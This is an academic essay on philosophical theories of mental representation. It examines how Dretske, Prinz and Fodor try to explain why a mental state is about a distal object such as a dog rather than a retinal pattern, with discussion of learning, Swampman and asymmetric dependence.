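A car's speedometer represents the speed of the car, though it registers only the rotation of the axle. de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, takes this example from Dretske, for whom the axle is merely the means by which the instrument does its job. One route may seem to be enough here, but engineers chose that job. For the bacterium, de Sá Pereira prefers the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that it reacts to the magnetic field and represents nothing, since talk of accuracy doesn't help explain how it moves. If Burge is right, it matters little that Dretske fails to find a determinate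 content for the bacterium.

### An animal that can learn new signs

Dretske next considered an organism with two ways of detecting the same thing. In Garson's illustration, a kangaroo rat has a state R that makes it avoid rattlesnakes, and either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake is enough to produce R. Since R occurs just as readily without the visual stimulus as with it, R isn't about that stimulus, and the same goes for the auditory one. The rattlesnake seems to be the only non-arbitrary candidate left. Both routes can involve the same sense, since a single sense can use several signs.

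Dretske saw that this argument, like his 1981 argument, did not rule out the possibility that R has the function of indicating a disjunction, "this sight or that sound". In that case, the rat would make no mistake when a rubber snake produced the right retinal pattern.

Dan Lloyd tried to use several routes without Dretske's further step. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes Lloyd's imaginary device Squint, which moves forward only when two light sensors fire together. Each sensor occasionally fires in the dark, but both seldom do so at once. On Lloyd's theory, the resulting state represents a single event that can set off both sensors. If there are several such events, it represents the one most probable given the state. For Squint, that event is a light in the region both sensors cover.

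The state doesn't represent the firing of the first sensor, although it guarantees that the sensor fired, because the represented object must be something on which both sensors depend. Lloyd also excludes artificial combinations of events, which rules out disjunctions. But this restriction needs a separate defence. Aizawa observes that if it limits representation to natural kinds, it excludes representations of cars and skyscrapers for no apparent reason.

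Dretske then considered an animal that can learn. Suppose the kangaroo rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, so that the smell alone now produces R. The list of stimuli that produce R has grown from two to three, and it may grow again. If R has had one function throughout, that function can't be to indicate "this sight or that sound", because the list has changed. Every stimulus on the list, old or new, was a sign of rattlesnakes. So Dretske concludes that R has the function of indicating a rattlesnake, even though at any given time it also carries information about a definite list of stimuli.

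Dretske's 1981 proposal used learning differently, making a concept's content depend on the period in which someone acquires it. In this argument, learning matters because it might always continue. Fodor later used open-ended lists of stimuli for a similar purpose in his own theory.

### Whether open-ended learning is enough

Dretske's conclusion depends on R having a single function that lasts through learning. He thought this followed from the mechanism continuing to serve the same need. In the discussion below *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, Ryder replies that it follows only that the mechanism keeps the function of serving that need, which it could do by indicating different things at different times. Learning often changes content, as when a student who had confused mass with weight comes to distinguish them. Garson defends Dretske by denying that the content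 was ever a list of stimuli, since the mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits.

Ryder also doubts that the list is open-ended in the way Dretske needs. An animal has a limited life and limited senses, so the list may be very long but still finite. If learning only adds stimuli, one candidate stays the same over time, namely the full list of stimuli the animal will ever respond to.

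The post suggests that a person can also stop responding to some stimuli. Someone who learned to recognise a bell under water and then moved to an underwater cavern might stop responding to the sound it makes in air. But people also stop responding to stimuli that used to mislead them, and Ryder asks how Dretske can tell the two kinds of loss apart.

Treating the longest list as the content has a drawback. If the rat learns to respond to the rustle of a harmless snake, that rustle goes on the list, and the rat's response to it counts as correct. A supporter of Dretske can object that the rat needs to avoid rattlesnakes, and that its ability to learn new signs evolved because it served this need. This seems a good reason to prefer "rattlesnake" to the list, but it depends more on the need and the evolutionary history than on the number of routes.

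Dretske says that the various stimuli have in common only the information they carry. This suggests another rival content, since R might mean "a stimulus of a kind that usually comes from rattlesnakes is present". This content concerns the stimulus, stays the same as the rat learns and needs no disjunction. It would also be true when a rubber snake fools the rat. Open-ended learning can't exclude it, because each newly learned sign fits the description as well as the old ones did. Dretske could reply that the rat has no use for a detector of snake-signs except as a way of avoiding snakes, but that reply again depends on what R is for.

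The argument also fails to rule out causes inside the rat's brain. The routes from the snake separate on their way to the rat's senses, but they have to join again somewhere in its brain. Suppose they join at a single neural state N, which then causes R. Every route passes through N, and learning a new sign means connecting a new stimulus to N. The argument therefore gives no reason to say that R is about the snake rather than about N.

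Dretske can avoid this by letting R be the state where the routes join, because no earlier state is then common to all of them. But if a later state occurs only when R causes it, the argument doesn't explain why that later state is about the snake and not R.

Dretske's use of probabilities raises a separate difficulty. According to the survey *Information and Content*, Loewer's 1987 paper *From Information to Intentionality* questioned how to interpret them. In the 1981 argument, R guarantees a dog only if we give papier-mâché dogs a probability of zero. Dretske defends such assumptions by comparing them to those of engineers, who work out how much information a voltmeter's pointer carries by assuming that the spring won't suddenly go soft. He admits that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, but finds the same looseness in our ordinary talk of knowing.

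This may be acceptable in an account of knowledge, but it is harder to accept in an account of content, because content isn't supposed to depend on what anyone takes for granted. Reading the probabilities as actual frequencies creates a different problem. If a person moves to a flat from which she sees nearly every dog side-on, the side-view pattern could become more probable than a dog given R, as the earlier figures show. But her move surely wouldn't change what R means. This objection applies less to the 1986 version, because a mechanism's function depends on its history and doesn't change when its owner moves.

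Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, questions whether Dretske can appeal to any fact about functions. One theorist may say that the rat has a state that means "rattlesnake". Another may say that the rat has a separate reaction to each stimulus, and that "rattlesnake" is a convenient name for the collection of reactions. Dennett doesn't think evolution settles which theorist is right.

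Dretske's best reply is that the first description lets us predict more. It leads us to expect that the rat will add the smell of rattlesnakes, but not the smell of a harmless plant, to the stimuli that produce R. A list of past stimuli doesn't help us predict the next one. Dennett can accept this as a good reason to use the first description. But Dretske wanted the stronger conclusion that R has a function that makes it false when a rubber snake sets it off, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe the rat in terms of snakes.

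## Theories that look to the causes present during learning

In his 1981 book, before he turned to functions in 1986, Dretske explained how a state can be false by dividing a learner's history into a training period and everything after it. What a state indicates during training becomes its content, and if something else triggers it later, the learner has made a mistake.

In his précis, Dretske compares a brain state to the blue ink on a map. Map-makers use blue ink to show where there is water, so a blue patch means that there is water in a certain place even if the map-maker made a mistake and there is none. Dretske thinks a brain state can acquire such a role through learning, without anyone assigning it. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with some kind of feedback, until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the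 child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

On this view, content belongs to the type of state, so later occurrences have the same content whatever causes them. This allowed Dretske to keep his strict definition of information, because R has to guarantee that a dog is present only while the person is learning, not afterwards.

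### Fodor's objections

Fodor made two objections in 1984, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is that nothing marks the end of training. Children learning a word sometimes use it correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and adults keep learning too. If training never ends, Dretske has no later period in which to place the errors.

The other objection concerns what would have happened during training. Suppose a child learns from dogs alone, and the day after the last lesson a fox sets off R. Dretske wants to call this an error. But the same fox would also have set off R if it had walked past a day earlier, during training. So we have as much reason to say that the child learned to recognise "a dog or a fox" as that it learned to recognise dogs. A theory of content can't settle the matter by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the child about dogs, because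 that intention has content too, which the theory can't take for granted.

Dretske could reply that only real possibilities matter. If no fox lives within a hundred miles of the lessons, R did guarantee a dog. But this reply implies that a second child, who learns from similar dogs in fox country and responds to everything as the first child does, has a state with a different content, although neither child has ever seen a fox.

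Cummins adds in *Covariance III*, a chapter on Dretske, that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly. Dretske could stipulate that a situation counts as learning only if it produces a perfect indicator, but then learning may never have occurred. The account also does not cover innate representations.

### Why training doesn't choose a link

Fodor's objections are about foxes, and a training period that met them would still not solve the distality problem. Suppose that 100 of a child's last 200 lessons include a dog, and that R occurs in exactly those lessons. Each dog caused R by way of the child's eyes, so one of a certain set of retinal patterns was also present in each of those 100 lessons, and none of them was present in the other 100. R's occurrences during the lessons therefore fit "there is a dog" and "one of these retinal patterns is present" equally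 well. The two differ only after the lessons, when the child sees a papier-mâché dog that produces one of the patterns with no dog present.

A more careful teacher could include papier-mâché dogs in the lessons and correct the child for responding to them. But the child can learn the difference only if the two kinds of dog affect her senses differently, perhaps because one kind moves or smells. A new set of stimulations that includes the movement or smell then fits the lessons as well as "dog" does. Whatever the lessons, the child's responses depend on what reaches her senses, so a theorist can always find a set of stimulations that matches those responses at least as well as the dogs do.

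Dretske discusses the seemingly similar problem of why a child learns the concept of water and not the concept of oxygen, when all the water she learns from contains oxygen. He proposes testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. She won't respond to them, so she has not become sensitive to oxygen. If we apply this test to the dog and the retinal pattern, the result favors the pattern, because a dog behind a hedge produces no response, while the right pattern produces one even without a dog.

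Dretske answers this use of his test by distinguishing the properties of a signal that trigger the child's response from the information those properties carry. The information becomes the content. But the triggering properties carry information about the retina as well as the dog, and nothing in the training favours one over the other. In 1981 Dretske relied on constancy mechanisms to select the dog.

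### States that learning recruits

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske gave learning a larger role. A state first indicates some condition. Learning gives the state control over a movement because the state indicates that condition, and the state then has the function of indicating it. For example, suppose a postman already goes into state R when he sees a dog. After several bites, he starts crossing the road whenever R occurs. On this account, R now has the function of indicating dogs, so if a papier-mâché dog makes him cross, R has misrepresented.

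Kubota (2024), in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護* (a defence of Dretske's semantics), finds the theory attractive because it offers a simple way to distinguish representation from correlation and to allow for error. Whether it also selects the right link depends on the word "because". R indicated dogs, but it also indicated retinal patterns, and the postman's brain connected R to crossing the road after R and pain had repeatedly occurred together. We can ask what explains their occurring together:

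```
            ↗  retinal pattern  →  R
dog nearby
            ↘  bite  →  pain
```

The retinal pattern causes R and screens off the dog from it, but the pattern doesn't cause the pain of a bite. The dog is a cause of both R and the pain, so it explains why they coincide. In the three-link example from the discussion of statistical theories, the probability of a dog given the pattern was about 0.82. If one dog in ten bites, and nothing else does, the probability of a bite is 0.1 given a dog and only 0.082 given the pattern. Once we know that there is a dog, learning whether the pattern is present doesn't change the probability of a bite, so the dog screens off the pattern from the bite.

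This seems to me the best argument that learning can favour the distal link.

It also rules out causes that are too far back in the causal chain, such as an open gate that let the dog out. The gate is a cause of both R and the pain, but only by way of the dog.

The argument applies only to states that learning has connected to some benefit or harm, but people can see and think about many things, such as distant stars, that have never rewarded or hurt them. It may also support the wrong description of the dog. The bites depended on the animal being one that bites, so perhaps R means "biter", which would also apply to a goose that bites. A critic can also insist that the postman's brain recruited R because it indicated a retinal pattern that usually comes from dogs. Dretske has to reply that the dog caused the bite and the pattern was only evidence of it.

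Fodor's fox example is a problem here too. In Dretske's strict sense, R indicated dogs during learning only if nothing else could have set it off. If a fox could have, R did not indicate dogs, so learning can't have recruited it to indicate them. A weaker notion of indication would avoid this problem, but in any such sense R also indicated "a dog or a fox". Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, although the failure points towards a better theory.

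### Prinz's two conditions

Jesse Prinz kept Dretske's emphasis on how a concept begins and added a condition about what would happen in other circumstances. He presented the theory in *The duality of content* (2000) and in his 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind*, where he argues that human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, states the theory as follows. A concept C refers to Xs if and only if:

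1. an X was C's incipient cause, which means that an X caused C to form; and
2. Xs nomologically covary with C, which means that Xs cause occurrences of C in all nearby possible worlds where the person has C.

A possible world is a way things could have been, and a nearby one differs little from the way things are. So the second condition depends on whether trees, for example, would still cause someone's concept of a tree if they were a little taller or her eyesight were a little different. Unlike the statistical theories, it doesn't depend on how often Xs have actually accompanied C.

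Each condition excludes candidates that the other allows. Philosophers often imagine a liquid, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. If XYZ filled the lakes of some nearby world, it would cause the concept of water there, so covariation alone would make the concept mean "water or XYZ". The incipient cause excludes XYZ, because nobody formed the concept by meeting it. But an incipient cause can be described in many ways, and it produces the concept through intermediaries. Someone who forms a concept on seeing a monarch butterfly has also seen a butterfly and an insect, and the monarch caused the concept by way of a retinal image. Prinz uses covariation to exclude these other candidates. In a passage that appears in Artiga (2012), *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, he writes that covariation makes his concept refer to "monarchs and monarch mimics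 but not to butterflies or retinal images". The incipient cause then excludes the mimics.

| Candidate | Did it cause the concept to form? | Does it covary, according to Prinz? | Does it covary, according to Artiga? |
|---|---|---|---|
| monarch | yes | yes | yes |
| monarch mimic | no | yes | yes |
| butterfly | yes | no | yes |
| retinal image of a monarch | yes | no | yes |

Artiga points out that whenever a monarch causes the concept C, a butterfly does too, since monarchs are butterflies, and so does a retinal image. Prinz can fairly answer that "butterflies cause C" is false if it means that butterflies in general do, because a cabbage white doesn't make anyone think of monarchs. But this reading doesn't help with retinal images. The image of a monarch with its wings open causes C in nearby worlds at least as reliably as monarchs do, since a monarch can go unseen. Other images can also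 cause C, but Prinz's condition requires only that Xs cause C, even if C can occur without them. It therefore resembles the forward probability, which also favoured the retinal pattern however many routes there were.

Artiga reports that the 2000 version also required Xs to cause C in virtue of being Xs. This requirement is met if, for example, a thing that caused C would not have done so if it had not been an X. The requirement counts against single retinal images, because a slightly different image would probably still have been an image of a monarch and still have caused C. It doesn't count against the whole set of monarch images, because an image outside the set would not have caused C. Artiga objects that the notion of "in virtue of" would settle what C means by itself. If we could use it, we could say that C means whatever causes it in virtue of being what it is, and drop both of Prinz's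 conditions.

### Monarchs with blue wings

Prinz also needs to separate the concept of a monarch from the concept of something that looks like one. He does so by asking what would happen if monarchs looked different. If blue-winged monarchs would still cause C, then C is a concept of a kind. If they would not, C is a concept of an appearance. He has a similar test for concepts of individuals, which is that among objects that look exactly alike, at most one would cause C. (This last test seems too strict. The concept of Judy is about an individual, but her identical twin Trudy could easily set it off.)

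The test about changed looks doesn't clearly solve the distality problem. Blue-winged monarchs would produce new retinal images, so if they still caused C, C would not be about the old images. Whether they would still cause C depends on how we imagine the change. If every monarch turned blue overnight, a person who knew only orange ones probably wouldn't respond with C. If monarchs had always been blue, she would have formed a concept from blue ones, and Prinz would have to explain why it is the same concept. He can't say that both concepts refer to monarchs, because reference is what he is trying to explain. He also can't easily appeal to what the concepts are made of, since on his view concepts consist of perceptual copies, and those copies would differ.

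Artiga raises the same difficulty with the case of John, who lost some of his sight in an unlikely childhood accident and can't tell oranges from tangerines. His concept should mean "orange or tangerine". But suppose the first thing to cause it was an orange, and that in nearby worlds he escaped the accident and applies it only to oranges. The theory then implies that it means "orange". Prinz could reply that John has a different concept in those worlds, but this again requires a way to tell concepts apart without using their content.

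In any case, tests for kinds, looks and individuals can't separate monarchs from butterflies or insects, which are all kinds. Artiga therefore offers Prinz a more general test. When two candidates X and Y satisfy both conditions, we look at the nearest worlds where Xs are not Ys and see whether Xs still cause C. If they do, C represents X and not Y. Artiga thinks this fails as well, because people make mistakes in other worlds too. Toys and other butterflies would also cause the monarch concept there, so causing C in another world doesn't show that C is about the cause. The test does worse with the dog and the retinal pattern, where it selects the pattern as what R represents. The pattern causes R even without a dog, but a dog without the pattern is usually one that nobody sees, so it doesn't cause R.

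Artiga's most general objection is that Prinz's account may be circular. Prinz uses the fact that trees would still cause someone's concept of a tree in nearby worlds to explain why the concept means "tree". But a natural explanation of that fact is that the concept means "tree", and if that is right, Prinz can't use the fact to explain the meaning. Prinz could reply that the fact is explained by the person's eyes and memory, which a scientist can describe without mentioning content. This is plausible for a tree that is slightly taller than usual, but much less plausible for blue monarchs, because we can't infer from how a person's eyes and memory respond to orange wings that blue monarchs would also cause her concept.

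### Whether the first cause should matter

Using the incipient cause to determine what a concept represents also raises problems. Artiga reports that the philosopher David Papineau objected in 2006 that a concept will plausibly come to represent whatever regularly triggers it, even if something else was the first cause. Suppose John forms a concept on seeing an alligator, never sees another, and applies the concept to crocodiles for the rest of his life, even becoming an expert on them. On Prinz's theory, he has been wrong about every crocodile. Similarly, a child whose first butterfly was a puppet would have a concept of puppets.

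According to Artiga, Prinz has two replies. One is that John at some point forms a new concept, whose incipient cause is a crocodile. Artiga answers that this change would have to happen at an exact moment, so John might be wrong about the 55th crocodile and right about the 56th. It is more natural to suppose that the meaning shifts gradually, but an incipient cause can't change gradually.

Prinz's other reply accepts the result. A fly swatter that its maker only ever uses as a paperweight is still a fly swatter, and Prinz thinks that origins matter to concepts in the same way. But it is a fly swatter because its maker intended it to be one, and Prinz can't appeal to intentions. Artiga also notes that the tool can be both a fly swatter and a paperweight, whereas the theory doesn't allow John's concept to be about both alligators and crocodiles.

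Suppose someone has always applied one concept equally to two species of tree. The concept should cover both, but on Prinz's theory it covers only the species she met first. (When a person leaves a concept's meaning to experts, Prinz allows several incipient causes, one for each of several members of the community, but that doesn't help someone who relies on no experts.) Prinz could count "a tree of one species or the other" as the incipient cause. But then "water or XYZ" counts too, and so does "one of these retinal images", which he needs to exclude. If he rejects all disjunctive causes, he excludes the set of retinal images, but his theory can no longer allow concepts that really do cover two things. Either way, the single image that was present when the concept formed remains a candidate, because it isn't disjunctive.

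### Swampman

Dretske and Prinz both make content depend on the past, and Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates a consequence of this. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces Swampman, a creature physically identical to some living person. Swampman walks to that person's house, looks out of the window, goes into state R and says there is a dog in the yard. Many people judge that Swampman is thinking about the dog. But Swampman has had no training, and learning has recruited none of its states, so R has no content on either of Dretske's learning accounts. Theories that appeal to evolutionary functions have the same consequence.

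According to Artiga, Prinz looked to nearby worlds partly to avoid this result. Swampman's brain is like the original's, so dogs would cause R in much the same circumstances. But Prinz's other condition leads to the same result. Lightning caused Swampman's R to form, and lightning doesn't covary with R, so R refers to nothing.

Defenders of historical theories can accept this and reply, as Ruth Millikan and Papineau do, that they are making an empirical claim about what content is in actual creatures, not analysing what people mean by the word. On that view, a judgement about an imaginary creature carries little weight, much as people's judgements about an imaginary liquid don't tell us what water is made of. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses this dispute. Dretske cared about history partly because he wanted content to explain behaviour. The postman crosses the road because R indicated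 dogs in the past, while Swampman would cross it because of a bolt of lightning.

Swampman makes it harder to accept that history determines whether a state is about a distant object or a nearer cause. The dog and the retinal pattern are causally related to Swampman's R just as they are to the original person's R. If the original's R is about the dog only because of past encounters with dogs, then nothing makes Swampman's R about the dog rather than the retinal pattern. If a dog bites Swampman on his tenth day, and learning strengthens the link between R and running away, then on Dretske's 1988 account R can acquire the function of indicating dogs, even though it responds to dogs exactly as it did on the first day. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to look instead to the causal laws that currently connect dogs, retinal patterns and R.

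## Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory

Jerry Fodor, whose 1984 objections did much to discredit the idea of a training period, proposed a theory that depends only on the causal laws in force at the present moment. He published it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in his 1990 essay "A Theory of Content, II". Many laws describe what causes R. Dogs cause it, foxes at dusk cause it, and so does the question of what kind of animal Fido is. Fodor's idea is that some of these laws hold only because another one does, and that R is about the kind of thing that appears in the law supporting the rest. Swampman could therefore think about dogs from its first moment, because the laws that apply to the original person apply to it too. (Prinz intended his own account to combine this theory with Dretske's, as Artiga (2012) notes.)

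### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the theory to three conditions. R means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause R;
2. for every Y that is not an X, if Ys as such actually cause R, then the law that Ys cause R depends asymmetrically on the law that Xs cause R; and
3. the dependence in (2) holds at a single time, not through a history.

A depends asymmetrically on B if A depends on B but B doesn't depend on A. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, gives the example of riding a bike, which requires having one, although a person can have a bike and never ride it. The words "as such" are there because a single animal has many properties, and Fido causes R by being a dog, not by belonging to the neighbours.

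The laws connect properties, such as being a dog, rather than individual animals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out when comparing Fodor's theory with Stampe's. They also allow exceptions, as the laws of geology do, so the law that dogs cause R can hold even if nobody notices a particular dog in the dark. Fodor offers the three conditions as sufficient for meaning, but not necessary. If R fails them, it might still get its content in some other way that the theory doesn't explain.

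Suppose a fox at dusk causes R. Foxes can cause R because they look like dogs and dogs cause R. If dogs didn't cause R, foxes wouldn't either. But if a person learned to tell the two animals apart, dogs would still cause R and foxes no longer would. The law that foxes cause R therefore depends on the law that dogs cause R, and not the reverse. On Fodor's theory, this asymmetry makes R mean "dog" and the response to the fox an error. The theory gets this result without appealing to a training period or good viewing conditions.

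The theory does less well with two kinds of thing that nobody can distinguish. People once couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite, the two kinds of jade. If either mineral had lost its power to cause their concept of jade, the other would have lost it too. The Encyclopedia points out that this dependence is symmetric, so on this theory the concept can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". It can't mean "jade" either, because the law about jade and the laws about the two minerals also depend on each other.

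Fodor saw error as one example of something more general, which he called robustness. A dog's lead hanging in the hall can make someone think of dogs, and so can another thought, but the resulting thought is about dogs whatever caused it. Rønning quotes Fodor as writing that "Information is ubiquitous but not robust; meaning is robust but not ubiquitous." Fodor later applied robustness to the distality problem, using it to argue that R is not about retinal patterns.

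### What it takes to break a law

Philosophers usually explain these dependences by imagining what would happen if we "broke" a law. To break the law that dogs cause R, we imagine that dogs lack the power to cause R, and then ask which other things could still cause it. Imagining a world without dogs wouldn't break the law, since on Fodor's view a law can hold even if nothing falls under it. The law that foxes cause R depends asymmetrically on the law that dogs do if worlds where only dogs cause R are closer to ours than worlds where only foxes do.

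The third condition requires the other laws to fail at the same moment as the basic one. Without it, Pavlov's experiments would be a counterexample. Food made Pavlov's dogs salivate, and a bell came to do so only because food already did. But the salivation doesn't mean "food" in the way a thought does. The bell's effect depends on the food's effect only historically, so if food suddenly stopped causing salivation, the bell could still cause it for a while. The condition also applies to a person who learns to use R for dogs by looking only at foxes. The dog law then arose from the fox law, but that doesn't make R mean "fox".

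Cummins asks in *Covariance II* how exactly we are supposed to break the laws. His example is about mice and shrews, but the same three possibilities exist for dogs and foxes:

| What changes | Do dogs cause R? | Do foxes cause R? |
|---|---|---|
| the doglike look no longer causes R | no | no |
| dogs no longer have that look | no | yes |
| foxes no longer have that look | yes | no |

Fodor's theory requires that if dogs didn't cause R, foxes wouldn't either, which is true only if we make the first change to the laws. It also requires that if foxes didn't cause R, dogs still would, and this requires the third change. Cummins objects that no single way of breaking the laws gives Fodor both results, but he admits that he has no decisive argument against someone who accepts this complication.

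We can reasonably test the two conditionals by imagining two different situations, since we often test conditionals that way. It is harder to defend choosing a world where people no longer respond to the doglike look over one where dogs look different. Dogs could easily have looked different, and it isn't obvious that such a world is further from ours. If dogs looked different, foxes would still cause R even though dogs didn't, and the theory couldn't treat the response to a fox as an error.

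In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam raises a similar doubt about the other half of the asymmetry. Pictures of cats make people say "cat". The closest possible worlds where the pictures don't do this may be ones where most people have no idea what cats look like, and there cats wouldn't make them say it either. Putnam allows that Fodor could reply that a few biologists in those worlds would still recognise a cat, so cats would sometimes cause the word. But the reply shows how much of the theory rests on judgements about situations that nobody normally considers.

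### One route from the dog to R

Fodor discussed the problem of nearer causes in 1990. In the simplest case, dogs cause R through a single retinal pattern, as in the three-link chain. The law that dogs cause R then consists of two other laws, that dogs cause the pattern and that the pattern causes R.

If the retinal pattern stopped causing R, dogs would stop causing it too, since they cause R only through the pattern. But if dogs came to look different, they could stop causing R, and the pattern would still cause R whenever something else produced the pattern. So the law that dogs cause R depends on the law that the pattern causes R, and not the reverse. The pattern meets all three of Fodor's conditions and the dog fails the second, so on his theory R means the retinal pattern.

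This result follows from the same reasoning that Fodor used to keep thoughts from being about causes that are too distant. When a fire produces smoke and the smoke makes someone think "smoke", the thought carries information about the fire. Fodor argues that the thought still isn't about the fire, because smoke would cause the thought even if fires stopped producing smoke, whereas fires would stop causing the thought if smoke stopped causing it. This explains well why the thought is about smoke, and it would also explain why R is about the dog and not the open gate that let the dog in. But every step still holds if we replace the fire with the dog and the smoke with the retinal pattern, so by the same reasoning R is about the pattern.

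A supporter of Fodor might object that this argument breaks the dog law by changing how dogs look, the second change in the table, when Fodor has to prefer the first in order to treat the fox as an error. But the first change doesn't make R about dogs either. If the closest way for dogs to stop causing R is for the pattern to stop causing it, then breaking the dog law breaks the pattern law. Breaking the pattern law also breaks the dog law, as before. Each law then depends on the other, as with jadeite and nephrite, so neither the dog nor the pattern meets the second condition. With a single route, Fodor's theory therefore gives R either the wrong content or no content, depending on which worlds are closest.

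### Many routes

Dogs cause R through many patterns, in the ear as well as the eye. For simplicity, we can suppose there are just two, a retinal pattern from how dogs look and an eardrum pattern from their barking. The table shows the effect of breaking each law. To break the law that dogs cause R, we suppose that dogs change both their looks and their bark.

| What loses its power to cause R | Do dogs still cause R? | Does the retinal pattern? | Does the eardrum pattern? |
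|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | no | yes | yes |
| the retinal pattern | yes | no | yes |
| the eardrum pattern | yes | yes | no |
| both patterns | no | no | no |

The dog law no longer depends on the retinal law, because a dog that can't cause R by its looks can still cause it by barking. This rules out the retinal pattern as the content of R, and the same reasoning rules out the eardrum pattern. But the dog isn't the content either, because the second condition requires every other law about R to depend on the dog law, and the first row shows that the two pattern laws don't. No law supports all the others, so the theory assigns R no content. The Encyclopedia's entry, by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, concludes that adding more routes changes the problem without solving it.

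This result applies to far more than dogs, because people respond to nearly everything around them through some pattern of sensory stimulation. Aizawa summarises a series of papers by Adams and himself as finding Fodor's conditions both too strong, in that states of human brains fail to meet them, and too weak, in that meaningless objects meet them. The result for many routes is an example of the conditions being too strong.

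R is an event in the brain, so causes that have nothing to do with perception, such as a dose of LSD or a well-placed electrode, could presumably set it off too. The electrode would do this whether or not dogs could, so its law doesn't depend on the dog law, and the second condition fails again. Fodor could perhaps restrict the theory to causes that act through the senses, but that would exclude the electrode without excluding the retinal and eardrum patterns.

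The last row of the table shows that the disjunction of the two patterns is a better candidate for what R means than dogs are. If neither pattern could cause R, dogs couldn't either, but both patterns could still cause R if dogs couldn't. So the law that dogs cause R depends on the law that one pattern or the other causes R, and this second law still holds if either pattern alone stops causing R. Unless something excludes this disjunction, R means "one of these patterns is present".

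### Fodor's replies of 1990

Fodor denied that his theory leads to proximal contents, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge his reasons in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. One of his arguments, which Rønning quotes at length, is about causal chains in general. If As cause Bs and Bs cause Cs, then the law that As cause Cs depends asymmetrically on the law that Bs cause Cs. Fodor asks why C doesn't then mean B, and answers that meaning requires robustness as well as dependence. C could mean B only if something other than a B sometimes caused a C, but in this chain a B also causes every C that an A causes.

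This would exclude the retinal pattern if R never occurred without it. But R does occur without it, for example when someone asks what kind of animal Fido is or when a lead in the hall brings dogs to mind. These are the kinds of case that Fodor uses to show that thoughts about dogs are robust, and they make R's dependence on the pattern robust too. They even seem to depend on the pattern in the way the theory requires. Fodor holds that the question causes R only because dogs do, and with a single route dogs cause R only because the pattern does. (Dependence doesn't always pass along a chain like this, but Fodor would have to say why it fails to do so here.)

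Rønning finds a related tension in Fodor's own examples. In the chain from fire to smoke to the thought "smoke", Fodor concludes that the thought means smoke. In his general argument about As, Bs and Cs, he concludes that Cs don't mean Bs. Rønning thinks these conclusions are consistent only if Bs are necessary for Cs in the general case, while things other than smoke can cause the thought "smoke". On that reading, the chain from dog to retinal pattern to R is like the smoke example, because R can occur without the pattern. Adams and Aizawa therefore have the stronger argument here.

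A further restriction in the same essay doesn't help either. Fodor requires the two laws he compares to be about what causes the same symbol. He added this requirement because the law that dogs cause R depends on laws about underlying mechanisms, such as the chemistry of neurons, and he didn't want the products of that chemistry to have meanings. But the law about the retinal pattern is also about what causes R, so it meets the requirement.

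Fodor's other argument, against the disjunction of all the patterns, is that the disjunction would be open-ended, because nobody could list every pattern that dogs can produce. This might matter for a theory based on laws. "Dog" is the sort of term that appears in a scientific law, whereas an endless list of patterns with nothing in common except their connection with dogs probably is not. If there is no law about the disjunction, it fails the first condition.

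This argument is stronger than the one about robustness, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that Fodor can't explain why the list of stimuli is open-ended in the way Dretske did, by saying that the animal could always learn a new sign, because Fodor's third condition considers only the laws that hold at one time. At any moment, the set of patterns to which a person's brain responds with R is already definite, though there may be far too many to write down. Fodor therefore has to claim that even this set is too miscellaneous to appear in a law. He may be right, but the second weakness is that this claim depends on a view about which properties can appear in laws, not on the dependences between laws that were supposed to solve the distality problem.

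The other weakness is more serious. Even if the disjunction is not a candidate for what R means, the individual patterns still cause R, and the laws about them still don't depend on the dog law. The argument rules out a stronger candidate than "dog", but "dog" still fails the second condition. Fodor wanted to state conditions under which R does mean "dog", so a theory on which no candidate meets the conditions doesn't achieve his aim.

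Fodor could change the second condition to ignore anything that lies on the way from Xs to R. When we test "dog", we would then disregard the patterns through which dogs cause R and ask only about other causes, such as foxes and questions. This would remove the open-ended disjunction and might well leave the dog as the only candidate. But the change that allows content to be more distant than the retina also makes it harder to rule out causes that are too distant. In the earlier fire example, when we test "fire" as the meaning of the thought "smoke", we would have to disregard smoke because it lies between fires and the thought. If fires were the only source of smoke, the thought could then mean "fire", a mistake that Fodor's original reasoning avoided.

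### Where actual and counterfactual chains cross

Fodor gave a different kind of answer to the problem in his 2008 book *LOT 2*. The blog discussion *Fodor's Done It Again* describes him as adapting Donald Davidson's idea of triangulation, in which an utterance refers to the point where the causal chain leading to the speaker crosses the one leading to an interpreter. Fodor applies this to thoughts instead of utterances and replaces the interpreter with a counterfactual version of the same thinker. On this view, a thought is about whatever is at the point where the causal chain that led to it crosses the chain that would have led to a thought of the same type in slightly different circumstances.

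Suppose a woman looks through the left-hand window, sees a dog in the yard from the side, and goes into mental state R. If she had looked through the right-hand window, she would have seen the dog from the front and also gone into R. The light reaching her eyes and the pattern on her retina differ between the two cases, but the same dog causes R in both.

The chains also share everything that led up to the dog's being there, including the open gate, so Fodor needs the first crossing reached when tracing the chains outward from the thinker. With that addition, the proposal handles Dretske's doorbell. If the listener moves across the room, different air carries the sound to her and her eardrum moves differently, so the chains first cross at the bell. The button lies further back. Unlike Dretske's own test, this one rules out both the button and the eardrum, and it does so without appealing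 to learning or to what hearing is for.

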